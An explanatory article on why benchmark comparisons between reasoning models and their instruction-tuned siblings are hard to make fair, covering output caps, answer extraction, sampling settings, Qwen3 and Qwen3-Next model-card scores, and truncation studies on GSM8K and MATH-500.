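# Reasoning models compared with instruction-tuned siblings in capability evaluations: why the comparison is hard to make fair

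## What is being compared, and how a benchmark turns text into a score

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. An instruction-tuned model, or instruct model, answers more directly. Many developers offer one of each in the same family and at about the same size (a sibling pair), and benchmark tables often print the two scores side by side. The difference between the scores depends not only on reasoning but also on how much text each model may write, how the evaluator finds the answer in that text, and how much the two models had in common to begin with.

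### Two ways of answering

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers bill by the token, and evaluators measure response length in tokens.

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from about 36 trillion tokens at this stage, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The developer then instruction-tunes the model by training it on example requests paired with good responses, and often on human preferences between responses, until it answers a request instead of continuing it.

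Training for reasoning usually relies on problems with checkable answers, such as maths or coding problems. A program checks the model's answer, and training makes outputs that end in a correct answer more likely. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the reward used to train DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 made this recipe public. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between special markers. The markers let software separate the reasoning trace from the answer, but they do not help the model reason. Neither part of the reward graded the reasoning itself, yet the model learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

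A benchmark question might ask how many minutes a train trip takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. An instruct model might write, "That is 2 hours and 25 minutes, so the trip takes 145 minutes." A reasoning model might first write a trace: "From 14:50 to 16:50 is 120 minutes, then 25 more, so 145. Let me check. 17:15 is minute 1,035 of the day and 14:50 is minute 890. The difference is 145. Good." After the marker that closes the trace, it adds, "The trip takes 145 minutes." Both answers are right, and the instruct model showed some working too. On hard problems the difference in length is much larger, and a trace can run past ten thousand tokens.

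Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in comparisons of this kind:

- GSM8K: grade-school maths word problems with a number as the answer, 1,319 of them in the test set.
- MATH-500: 500 problems from mathematics competitions, with answers that may be formulas as well as numbers.
- AIME: an American invitational mathematics contest, 30 hard problems a year, each with a whole number as the answer.
- MMLU: four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
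- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry; most evaluators use its harder "Diamond" subset.
- IFEval: requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.

### Three kinds of sibling pair

Some siblings are separate checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that a developer trained from one base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open family of this kind, with Base, Think and Instruct models, and reports results for Think and Instruct after each stage of their training. In the summer of 2025 the Qwen team announced, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" and would train the two kinds of model separately for quality. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin's account from inside the team, explains that customers wanted an instruct model to be brief,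 cheap and strict about format, while a thinking model is rewarded for spending tokens on hard problems. A model that merged the two tended to be mediocre at both unless the team curated the mixed data carefully.

Separate checkpoints share an architecture, a size and normally a base model, but the data and goals of their later training differ. A gap between their scores reflects all of those differences. Release dates also matter. Qwen released the largest Instruct model of this series on 21 July 2025 and its Thinking counterpart four days later, about as close together as such releases get. VentureBeat reports that the Instruct model scored 51.8 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, up from 32.9 for the April version with thinking off. Comparing the July Thinking model with the April version in that mode would have attributed those 19 points to reasoning.

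Another kind of pair consists of a finished instruct model and a version of it trained further on traces written by another model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists two examples, s1.1-7B and OpenThinker-7B, both made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The starting weights are known exactly, but one sibling has had extra training, at a later date, on the work of a much stronger teacher, and the gain may come partly from what the teacher knew. Model names don't reliably show which model the training started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, although it looks like another relative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

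On paper, the closest match is a hybrid model, which the user can run with reasoning on or off. Both modes have the same weights, size and date. The original Qwen3 models are hybrids. The Qwen team trained the flagships for reasoning first, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of responses with and without a reasoning trace. The smaller models were trained to imitate the larger ones in both modes, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. To switch reasoning off, the software starts the response with an empty reasoning section, and the model continues with its answer.

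A hybrid model with reasoning off is not quite equivalent to an instruct model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off on the 2024 AIME problems. Its responses averaged 4,062 tokens and contained 184 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1,729 tokens and contained none. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also finds that reasoning behavior leaks into responses with thinking off. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 are different generations, so comparing them is weak evidence that hybrid training causes the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained three models from the same 7B starting point, with 80,000 examples each: one only on responses with reasoning traces, one only on responses without them, and one on a mixture.

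On MATH-500 the trace-only model scored 86.7% and the no-trace model 53.1%, a gap of 33.6 points. The hybrid scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with thinking off, a gap of 8.7 points. The measured benefit of reasoning therefore differed by a factor of nearly four depending on the kind of pair. With thinking off, the hybrid still wrote 2,971 tokens per problem, about seven times as many as the no-trace model. On AIME, where the hybrid's direct answers were short, the two gaps were closer, at 31 and 24 points. The amount of this leakage also depends on the training recipe, and Wang and colleagues found recipes that reduce it a good deal.

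### From text to score

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, treats a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline: prompt, generated text, extractor, normalised answer, score. A long trace can behave differently from a short answer at every stage.

The evaluator first writes a prompt and wraps it in the model's chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the response begins. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without it. A hybrid model's template also contains the switch that turns reasoning on or off, so the two modes never receive exactly the same input. Sometimes the wording of the prompt has to differ too. The usual LiveCodeBench prompt includes an instruction to return only the program, which the Qwen team deleted when it tested the thinking mode.

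Then the model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The sampling settings control how random the pick is. Temperature 0 always takes the most likely token, and top-p discards the unlikely ones. A small change can affect more later picks in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* uses temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with thinking on, and temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 with it off.

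Generation stops when the model finishes or reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens the evaluator allows. The reasoning trace and the answer both count toward the cap, so a reasoning model can reach it before writing any of the answer. OpenAI warns customers that they may pay for such a response and see nothing, and advises them to reserve at least 25,000 tokens at first. The truncation rate, the share of responses cut off by the cap, is the first thing to check when a score looks oddly low.

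Answer extraction turns the remaining text into something a program can mark. In Verma's test, three plausible extraction rules gave the same GSM8K responses scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. With a reasoning model, the evaluator must first remove the trace. The example code that Qwen publishes for its Thinking models keeps whatever follows the last closing marker. If the response hit the cap before the marker appeared, the code treats the entire output as the answer. A rule that takes the last number would then return the last figure in the unfinished trace, which might be 890 in the train example.

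On multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can avoid extracting an answer from text by looking at the probability the model gives each answer letter as its next token. This works only if a letter belongs there, and a reasoning model starts with its trace instead. Verma applied the method with the prompt in a chat template to a model recorded as Qwen3-14B and got 21.1% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model scored 75% to 77% when it wrote out its answers.

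To grade the extracted answer, a program may compare strings, test whether two formulas are equivalent or run the submitted code; otherwise a second language model judges whether the answer is right. String comparison can reject "145 minutes" when the reference is "145". A reasoning trace left in the response distorts grading most in a test like IFEval, where an answer within the word limit fails because the program also counts the words in the trace.

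Last comes averaging. Most comparisons report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. With N questions, k attempts at each and cᵢ correct attempts at question i, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ / k).

The Qwen team takes 64 attempts at each AIME problem and 10 at each GPQA-Diamond question. Repeated attempts matter because AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. They average out the randomness in a model's answers, but a different set of 30 questions might still favour the other sibling. They also take far more compute for a reasoning model, which is one reason an evaluator may be tempted to run too few.

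### Three meanings of "fair"

Under *identical settings*, both models get the same token cap, temperature and prompt. Hochlehnert and colleagues use a temperature of 0.8 and a cap of 32,768 tokens for every model in the first half of their study. This rule is easy to state and check, but it can still favour one side, because a cap that is generous for an instruct model may be far too small for its reasoning sibling. When *When are likely answers right?* (2026) turned on thinking for Qwen3 models without changing the cap, accuracy often fell on three of six datasets, mainly because responses reached the cap before finishing.

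*Each model at its own best settings* means that the evaluator tunes each model separately or follows its developer's advice. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend this for temperature and top-p and use it for their final results. The comparison then shows what each model can do, regardless of how much compute it uses.

*Equal resources* means that both models get the same number of tokens, or the same amount of money or time, per question. If the instruct model writes short answers, it may use the remainder for more attempts. These attempts are commonly combined by majority voting, where the most frequent answer counts.

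These rules can give different results. Suppose, for example, that the instruct model needs about 500 tokens per question and the reasoning model about 6,000.

| Rule | Conditions | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | Cap of 2,000 tokens, one attempt | 72% | 41% |
| Own best settings | Cap of 4,000 for instruct, 32,000 for reasoning; one attempt | 73% | 84% |
| Equal resources | About 6,000 tokens per question; instruct votes over 12 attempts | 86% | 84% |

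The instruct model leads in the first row because most of the reasoning model's traces never finish. It trails in the second and leads slightly in the third. All the numbers are correct, but readers who saw only one row, labeled "accuracy", would not know about the other two. The ranking can also change within a single rule, since a cap of 32,000 for both models would have put the reasoning model ahead.

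### Effort levels

By late 2026, the choice is often among several levels of reasoning effort, rather than between two models or between reasoning on and off. Most current language models have had some training for reasoning, as Raschka points out, and many let the user set how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI lists seven effort levels across its range: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but sibling models do not all offer the same ones. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts "none", while GPT-6.1 Sol starts at "low". GPT-6.2 Astra also returns an error for "none", so an evaluator who wants a version without reasoning has to use a different model.

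An effort label also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of text. At the same effort level, OpenAI's models write fewer reasoning tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones. DeepSeek trained each of V4's three modes with its own context window and length penalty. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, accepts any effort value between 0 and 1. In the GPT-5.6 results that Raschka shows, a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort, so the ranking depends on which effort settings the evaluator picks.

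The "off" condition has the same problem. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares several recent models with and without reasoning under the same 8,192-token cap. The condition without reasoning sets effort to "none" for GPT-5.4 but to "minimal" for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, which may still allow some reasoning.

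## Qwen3-Next: one developer's settings for a reasoning model and its instruct sibling

In September 2025 the Qwen team released Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B as two separate models, Instruct and Thinking, with separate advice on how to run each. The pair is a real example of comparing each model at the settings its developer considers best. Both models have 80 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and both were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Only Thinking produces a separate reasoning section, and it always does, because its chat template opens the section before the model writes its first token.

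### The scores on the two model cards

A model card is the page a developer publishes with a model's weights, usually with benchmark scores and instructions for use. Qwen's card for Thinking compares it with three other Qwen models and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, all in thinking mode. Its card for Instruct compares it with three Qwen models that answer without a reasoning section. Neither card includes the sibling's scores, so readers have to combine figures from both to compare the two models. The cards share 21 benchmarks.

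| Benchmark | What it tests | Instruct | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition maths | 69.5 | 87.8 | +18.3 |
| HMMT25 | Competition maths | 54.1 | 73.9 | +19.8 |
| PolyMATH | Maths in many languages | 45.9 | 56.3 | +10.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 56.6 | 68.7 | +12.1 |
| LiveBench | A mixture of tasks | 75.8 | 76.6 | +0.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.9 | 77.2 | +4.3 |
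| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many fields | 58.8 | 60.8 | +2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with up to ten options | 80.6 | 82.7 | +2.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | MMLU with corrected answers | 90.9 | 92.5 | +1.6 |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro in many languages | 76.7 | 78.7 | +2.0 |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge in many languages | 78.9 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 87.6 | 88.9 | +1.3 |
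| MultiIF | Checkable instructions over several turns | 75.8 | 77.8 | +2.0 |
| BFCL-v3 | Calling software tools | 70.3 | 72.0 | +1.7 |
| TAU1-Retail | Simulated customer service | 60.9 | 69.6 | +8.7 |
| TAU1-Airline | Simulated customer service | 44.0 | 49.0 | +5.0 |
| TAU2-Retail | Simulated customer service | 57.3 | 67.8 | +10.5 |
| TAU2-Airline | Simulated customer service | 45.5 | 60.5 | +15.0 |
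| TAU2-Telecom | Simulated customer service | 13.2 | 43.9 | +30.7 |
| WritingBench | Writing | 87.3 | 84.6 | −2.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 82.7 | 62.3 | −20.4 |

The thinking model leads on 18 benchmarks, ties on one and trails on two. The difference is below five points on GPQA and the knowledge tests, and close to 20 in competition maths. It is largest in simulated telecom support, where the model has to use tools over a long conversation.

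A different choice of benchmarks would have changed the tally. Neither model card includes SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives SimpleQA scores for two slightly older Qwen pairs, and the Instruct model scores higher in both: 54.3 to 47.0 in the larger pair and 22.1 to 19.2 in the smaller.

The comparison columns on the two cards have enough figures to calculate the same gaps for three more pairs. Each cell below gives the score without a reasoning section, then the score with one.

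| Pair | AIME25 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (hybrid) | 20.2 / 72.9 | 54.6 / 68.4 | 29.1 / 60.6 | 34.1 / 48.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 61.3 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 73.4 | 43.2 / 66.0 | 69.0 / 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 70.3 / 92.3 | 77.5 / 81.1 | 51.8 / 74.1 | 79.2 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 69.5 / 87.8 | 72.9 / 77.2 | 56.6 / 68.7 | 82.7 / 62.3 |

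On AIME25, the gap between thinking and non-thinking scores is 53 points for the hybrid and 18 to 24 points for the pairs of separate models. The gap is smaller in those pairs mostly because their instruct models score 40 to 50 points higher than the hybrid does with thinking off. On Arena-Hard, thinking raises the hybrid's score by 14 points, but the separate thinking model scores about the same as its instruct sibling in the 235B pair and lower in the other two. Instruct's 20-point lead in the Qwen3-Next pair therefore can't be a general effect of reasoning.

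These figures are not entirely certain. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* reports 80.5 for the 30B Thinking model on AIME25, while Qwen's model card reports 85.0. Using the lower score would cut the gap between that model and its instruct sibling from 23.7 points to 19.2.

### Recommended settings, and the settings behind the scores

Qwen recommends an output length of 32,768 tokens for Thinking on most queries, and 81,920 for benchmarks on very hard problems, such as those from maths and programming competitions. It recommends 16,384 for Instruct. For temperature and top-p, it recommends that Thinking and Instruct use the values it had used for the hybrid Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, respectively.

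Qwen recommends the same answer-format instructions, word for word, for both models. On multiple-choice questions, the recommended prompt asks for only the letter of the choice, in a labelled field. On maths problems, it asks both models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. If Qwen followed its own advice, Instruct worked through each problem in its visible answer to score 69.5 on AIME25.

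For competition problems, the recommended cap is five times as large for Thinking as for Instruct, though Thinking's responses aren't necessarily five times as long. A cap affects only responses that would exceed it, so a larger one would help Instruct only on questions where its responses are now cut off at 16,384 tokens. Qwen doesn't publish how often that happens. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) gives a rough idea from a smaller related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which averaged 7,400 tokens per AIME25 problem. That is less than half the recommended cap, though some responses may have been much longer.

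Giving the thinking model the instruct model's cap would matter much more. In the same paper, the hybrid Qwen3-4B with thinking on scored 42.6 on AIME25 with a 16K-token cap, which cut off 55.7% of its responses. With a 64K cap, it scored 68.5 and only 1.2% of its responses were cut off. The unequal caps on the Qwen3-Next cards thus mainly let the Thinking model finish its responses, but they don't show how the two models would compare under a tight token limit.

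These settings are recommendations, and neither Qwen3-Next card gives the settings that produced the reported scores or the number of attempts Qwen averaged. The AIME25 score of 69.5 must be an average over several attempts, because a single attempt at the 30 problems could give 66.7 or 70.0 but nothing in between.

Qwen probably tested the Qwen3-Next Thinking model with an output length of 81,920 tokens for PolyMATH and all reasoning and coding tasks, and 32,768 for everything else. Qwen reports using these lengths for an older model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, in a footnote to that model's July 2025 card. The Qwen3-Next card reprints the older model's scores unchanged in a comparison column, and the columns would not be comparable if the lengths differed. The Instruct card gives no output length for any of its benchmark scores.

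Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found nearly the same gap in mathematics. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* caps output at 16,384 tokens and sets the temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models get a temperature of 0.6 and the largest output their developer allows. If the developer recommends a temperature, that is used instead. The methodology lists "identical conditions" for all models among its principles, but in practice the conditions are identical only among models of the same kind.

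The website Design for Online republishes the company's results. On AIME25, its page *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct* lists a score of 66.3 for the instruct model, and *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Thinking* lists 84.3 for the reasoning model. Both scores are a little over three points below Qwen's own figures, and the gap between the models is 18.0 points instead of 18.3. The gap shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.1 on GPQA, and from 2.1 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro.

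The methodology page may be newer than these runs, but if similar rules applied, the AIME25 result is good evidence that Qwen didn't inflate the gap by testing one sibling more favourably. It doesn't show how the siblings would compare under equal caps, because Artificial Analysis also gives the reasoning model a higher cap. The gap also depends on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis has Thinking ahead by 21 points on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, compared with 1.3 points on IFEval in the model cards.

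### Why Qwen split its hybrid model

Qwen had released separate reasoning and instruct models before. In April 2025, it followed QwQ, a reasoning model, and the Qwen2.5 instruct models with hybrids that combined the two types. It separated them again that July, announcing in its documentation that Instruct-only and Thinking-only models "are coming back" and crediting community input and further research.

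The team said it separated the models for the sake of quality. Lin recalls that at the start of 2025 the team had hoped for something more ambitious than a switch between two modes, a single model that would infer from the prompt how much reasoning a question needed. Lin concedes that "we did not get everything right" in trying to merge the modes while also improving the data. In the same year, Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek with V3.1 and the makers of GLM-4.5 did the opposite and put both modes into one model.

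Scores for the 235B model before and after the split show how much the gap between siblings changed at a fixed size. The hybrid's scores with thinking off come from VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2*, and its scores with thinking on come from Qwen's July model card.

- **MMLU-Pro:** the hybrid scored 75.2 with thinking off and 82.8 with it on. The separate models scored 83.0 and 84.4, so the gap fell from 7.6 points to 1.4.
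- **LiveCodeBench:** the hybrid scored 32.9 and 55.7, the separate models 51.8 and 74.1. Both sides gained almost 19 points, and the gap stayed at about 22.
- **AIME25:** the score without thinking more than doubled, to 70.3, so it must have been below 35.2 before. With thinking it rose from 81.5 to 92.3. The gap fell from more than 46 points to 22.

The split may not be the cause, since the July models also had three more months of development. But an estimate of how much reasoning adds in competition maths would have been more than twice as large with the April models as with the July ones, even though both came from the same developer and were the same size.

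Qwen later moved away from separate reasoning and instruct models. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, lists Qwen3.5 among the models whose thinking users can switch on and off.

### How direct is an instruct model?

The gap has narrowed partly because some instruct models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Marie, who tests models for a newsletter on running AI cheaply, noticed that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored almost 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3-4B with thinking off. On such problems it wrote thousands of tokens of questions to itself, hesitations and partial attempts before answering. Several other recent instruct models did the same.

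To measure this, Marie built AIME-Instruct, which combines the AIME problems with a new prompt and rules meant to keep a model from thinking. Marie tested recent models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Ministral 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Instruct, under several token budgets, one of them unlimited. Older models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 served as reference points. Many of the instruct models needed a substantial budget for reasoning, and the amount varied widely between models of similar size. Marie concludes that accuracy scores on such tests are increasingly misleading unless the evaluator also reports the number of tokens used.

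*Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* has the token counts for the pair that caught Marie's attention, with average response length in brackets:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 26.9 (7,200) | 20.2 (5,500) | 45.0 (2,300) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 60.4 (7,900) | 46.1 (7,400) | 64.4 (4,800) |
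| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 73.6 (18,000) | 68.3 (22,300) | 56.8 (10,700) |

The dedicated instruct model wrote more than the hybrid with thinking off on all three benchmarks, and about twice as much on GPQA. Any customers who wanted shorter answers from the split didn't get them on hard problems. But length explains only part of the improvement. On AIME24 the instruct model wrote about 10% more and scored more than twice as high. On GPQA it beat the hybrid with thinking on, using less than half the tokens. Better training must account for much of the difference, so Marie's subtitle, which attributes many benchmark gaps to token caps, is only partly right for this pair.

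The hybrid's wordiness with thinking off also varies by benchmark. The 4,062 tokens that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B were on AIME. On MATH-500 it used 958 tokens, compared with 703 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and on GPQA it used 1,365, compared with 775. Words such as "wait" also appeared in these shorter responses. The paper's tables list 646 of them on MATH-500 and 616 on GPQA, although its text gives the 646 figure for AIME.

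The accuracy comparison in that study is less certain because it reports two MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 59.9% in one table and 75.0% in another. Qwen3-8B with thinking off scored 82.9%, so its lead is either 23 points or 8. Output lengths also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues measured 4,636 tokens for Qwen3-4B with thinking off on AIME24, compared with 7,200 in the table above.

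On easy questions, an instruct model can be brief if the prompt demands it. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were told not to reason while answering 500 GSM8K problems. Instruct averaged 24 tokens and Thinking averaged 575, though the cap of 1,024 tokens may have lowered Thinking's average. With a neutral prompt, Instruct's responses were closer in length to those it gave when asked to reason than to those it gave when told not to, so its default on school arithmetic is to show its working.

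Whether a model reasons visibly before answering depends as much on the form of the question as on the model. In *Thinking Inertia*, a judge model (GPT-5.5) checked whether the text before each answer contained an actual step of inference. With six models at their "off" or lowest reasoning setting, it found such steps in 5% of responses to yes/no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to maths problems without answer options. When the researchers turned multiple-choice maths questions into yes/no questions about a proposed answer, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses with visible inference fell from 87% to 37%, while accuracy barely changed.

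An explicit instruction to answer without reasoning lowered the share on open-ended maths problems only to 62%. Average accuracy on these problems fell by about 15 points among the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely.

The researchers also tried a stronger method on three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They began each response with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model had to fill in an answer first. Accuracy on the open-ended problems, from GSM8K and MATH, fell from 83.8% with thinking switched off to 32.8% with this method. This may overstate the loss, because the unusual opening led to some confused responses and the grading ignored later corrections. Even so, much of these models' maths score without a reasoning section seems to depend on reasoning in the answer itself.

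## Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off under the same output cap

The Qwen team recommends a larger output cap for Qwen3-Next Thinking than for its instruct sibling. Giving both the same cap can reverse the result, even though it looks fairer. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid model Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. With a cap of 256 tokens, it answered 87.5% of grade-school maths questions correctly with thinking off and 18.0% with it on. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes scored about the same.

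### GSM8K from 128 to 2,048 tokens

The researchers ran all 1,319 GSM8K test questions in both modes. They set the temperature to 0 to keep random sampling from obscuring the effect of the cap.

| Cap | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Average tokens, off | Average tokens, on | Traces finished, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8% | 3.0% | 113 | 128 | 0% |
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 146 | 255 | 1.4% |
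| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 152 | 460 | 37.4% |
| 2,048 | about 93% | 93.1% | 153 | 744 | 92.8% |

With thinking off, answers averaged about 150 tokens, and nearly all fit within a 512-token cap. With thinking on, the median response needed 540 tokens, so the same cap cut off most responses. Of the responses that finished within the cap, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of those that didn't.

If the program found no boxed or labelled answer, it took the last number in the text, so unfinished responses were sometimes marked correct. Nie and colleagues argue that this favours the thinking mode, whose accuracy at 512 tokens would otherwise fall below 6%. That figure matches a much stricter rule, which accepts only answers with an explicit "Final answer" label. Only 6.1% of the thinking responses had one. The figure can't come from ignoring unfinished responses, because the finished ones alone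 would give 37%. The strict rule would also have sharply lowered the score with thinking off at 256 tokens, where only 0.6% of responses had the label.

Qwen does not recommend temperature 0 for either mode. In a check on 200 questions at temperature 0.7 and a cap of 256, the model scored 62.0% with thinking off and 5.0% with it on. Both scores were lower than at temperature 0, but the gap was still 57 points.

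### A formula for accuracy under a cap

Every response either finishes or reaches the cap. The overall accuracy is therefore a weighted average of two accuracies:

accuracy = (share finished × accuracy when finished) + (share cut off × accuracy when cut off)

For Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, this gives

0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.370 + 0.199 = 0.569,

which is the measured 56.9%. The match is no evidence for a theory, since the formula only splits the score into its parts. It becomes a forecast when an evaluator holds the two accuracies fixed and asks what would happen if more traces finished. With thinking off, the model scored 0.931 at this cap. If F is the share of traces that finish, thinking catches up when

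F × 0.990 + (1 − F) × 0.318 = 0.931,

so F = (0.931 − 0.318) / (0.990 − 0.318) = 0.613 / 0.672 = 0.912.

About 91% of traces must finish for the two modes to score equally. This closely matches the measurements at 2,048 tokens, where 92.8% finished and the scores were about equal. An evaluator can estimate the inputs from a small sample. In 20 trials, Nie and colleagues used random samples of 50 GSM8K questions to predict the accuracy at each cap, with a typical error of 3.5 points.

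The formula's weak point is its assumption that the two accuracies stay fixed as the cap changes. Easier questions need shorter traces, so they finish first, and the 99.0% accuracy for traces that finish within 512 tokens is measured mostly on easy questions. With a larger cap, the model also finishes harder questions, and it gets more of those wrong. Using the 512-token accuracies, the formula predicts 94.2% at 2,048 tokens, about one percentage point above the model's actual score.

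The assumption that both accuracies stay constant as the cap rises fails badly on the harder MATH-500 problems. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only one of 500 traces (0.2%) finished, and its answer was right, so accuracy among finished responses was 100%. At 2,048 tokens, 17.8% finished, and 78.7% of those were right. Accuracy among the cut-off responses rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, as longer partial traces more often contained the answer. With both accuracies held at their 1,024-token values, the predicted score at 2,048 tokens would have been 32%, but the model scored 44%.

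The same sorting by difficulty occurs with thinking off. At 256 tokens on GSM8K, 94.4% of the finished direct answers were right, compared with about 32% of the unfinished ones. Part of this gap therefore comes from the difficulty of the questions, not just the interruption. Comparing both modes on the same set of questions, such as those where the trace finished, avoids this problem. Nie and colleagues give a version of the formula that does this and report that it leads to the same conclusions.

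### Truncation rate as a diagnostic

Verma also ran Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set, evidently with thinking off, and changed only the cap.

| Cap | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The truncation rate explains why accuracy is low in the first rows and high in the last. From the accuracy column alone, a reader might think the first rows describe a model that can't do arithmetic and the last a good one. When a score is low and many responses reach the cap, Verma advises raising the cap and measuring again. If few responses reach it, the evaluator should check the prompt, the extraction rule or the model itself.

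With thinking off and a 256-token cap, Nie and colleagues measured 87.5%, 36 points more than Verma did for the same model and benchmark. Truncation again accounts for most of the difference, since it affected 11% of responses in Nie and colleagues' study and 59% in Verma's. Given enough room, Verma's responses averaged about 290 tokens and those of Nie and colleagues about 150, perhaps because the prompts differed. A cap that is large enough with one prompt may be too small with another, even for an instruct model.

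Raising the cap has little effect once responses fit within it. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, none from wrong to right, and the average length rose from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous cap therefore needn't use much more compute. Verma recommends choosing the cap on a separate sample of questions and reporting it with the distribution of response lengths, the truncation rate and the conditions that stop generation. For reasoning models, the evaluator should also count trace and answer tokens separately. In Verma's run with thinking on and a cap of 256, the trace took all 256 tokens, leaving none for the answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

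Nie and colleagues repeated part of their study with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. When a trace hit the cap, they gave the model a short extra pass to state an answer. On GSM8K it scored 19.9% at 256 tokens, 59.6% at 512 and 63.8% at 1,024, while the share of responses that needed the extra pass fell from 85.2% to 13.0% and then 1.4%. The early gains came with fewer interruptions, as with Qwen. But the cap can't explain why more than a third of the answers were still wrong at 1,024 tokens. On MATH-500 the score rose from 28.4% at a cap of 1,024 to 49.0% at 4,096. This model has no thinking-off mode, so the results show that small caps also hurt another model family but don't measure a gap between siblings.

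### Newer models and harder questions

Nie and colleagues conclude that the penalty for thinking under a small cap grows with model size, but their GSM8K results with a 512-token cap fit another explanation better.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 questions) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 |
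| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 |

Within each generation, model size made almost no difference to the gap, but the gap doubled from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 produces longer traces. The median on GSM8K was 993 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 540 for Qwen3-8B. An evaluator who keeps an old cap for continuity may therefore record a decline when a developer releases a better model.

Even a 4,096-token output cap was too low for Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on in a test of 200 school arithmetic questions. The model scored 98.0% with thinking off and 87.5% with it on. The cap cut off 53 of the thinking traces, and the model answered 144 of the other 147 questions correctly.

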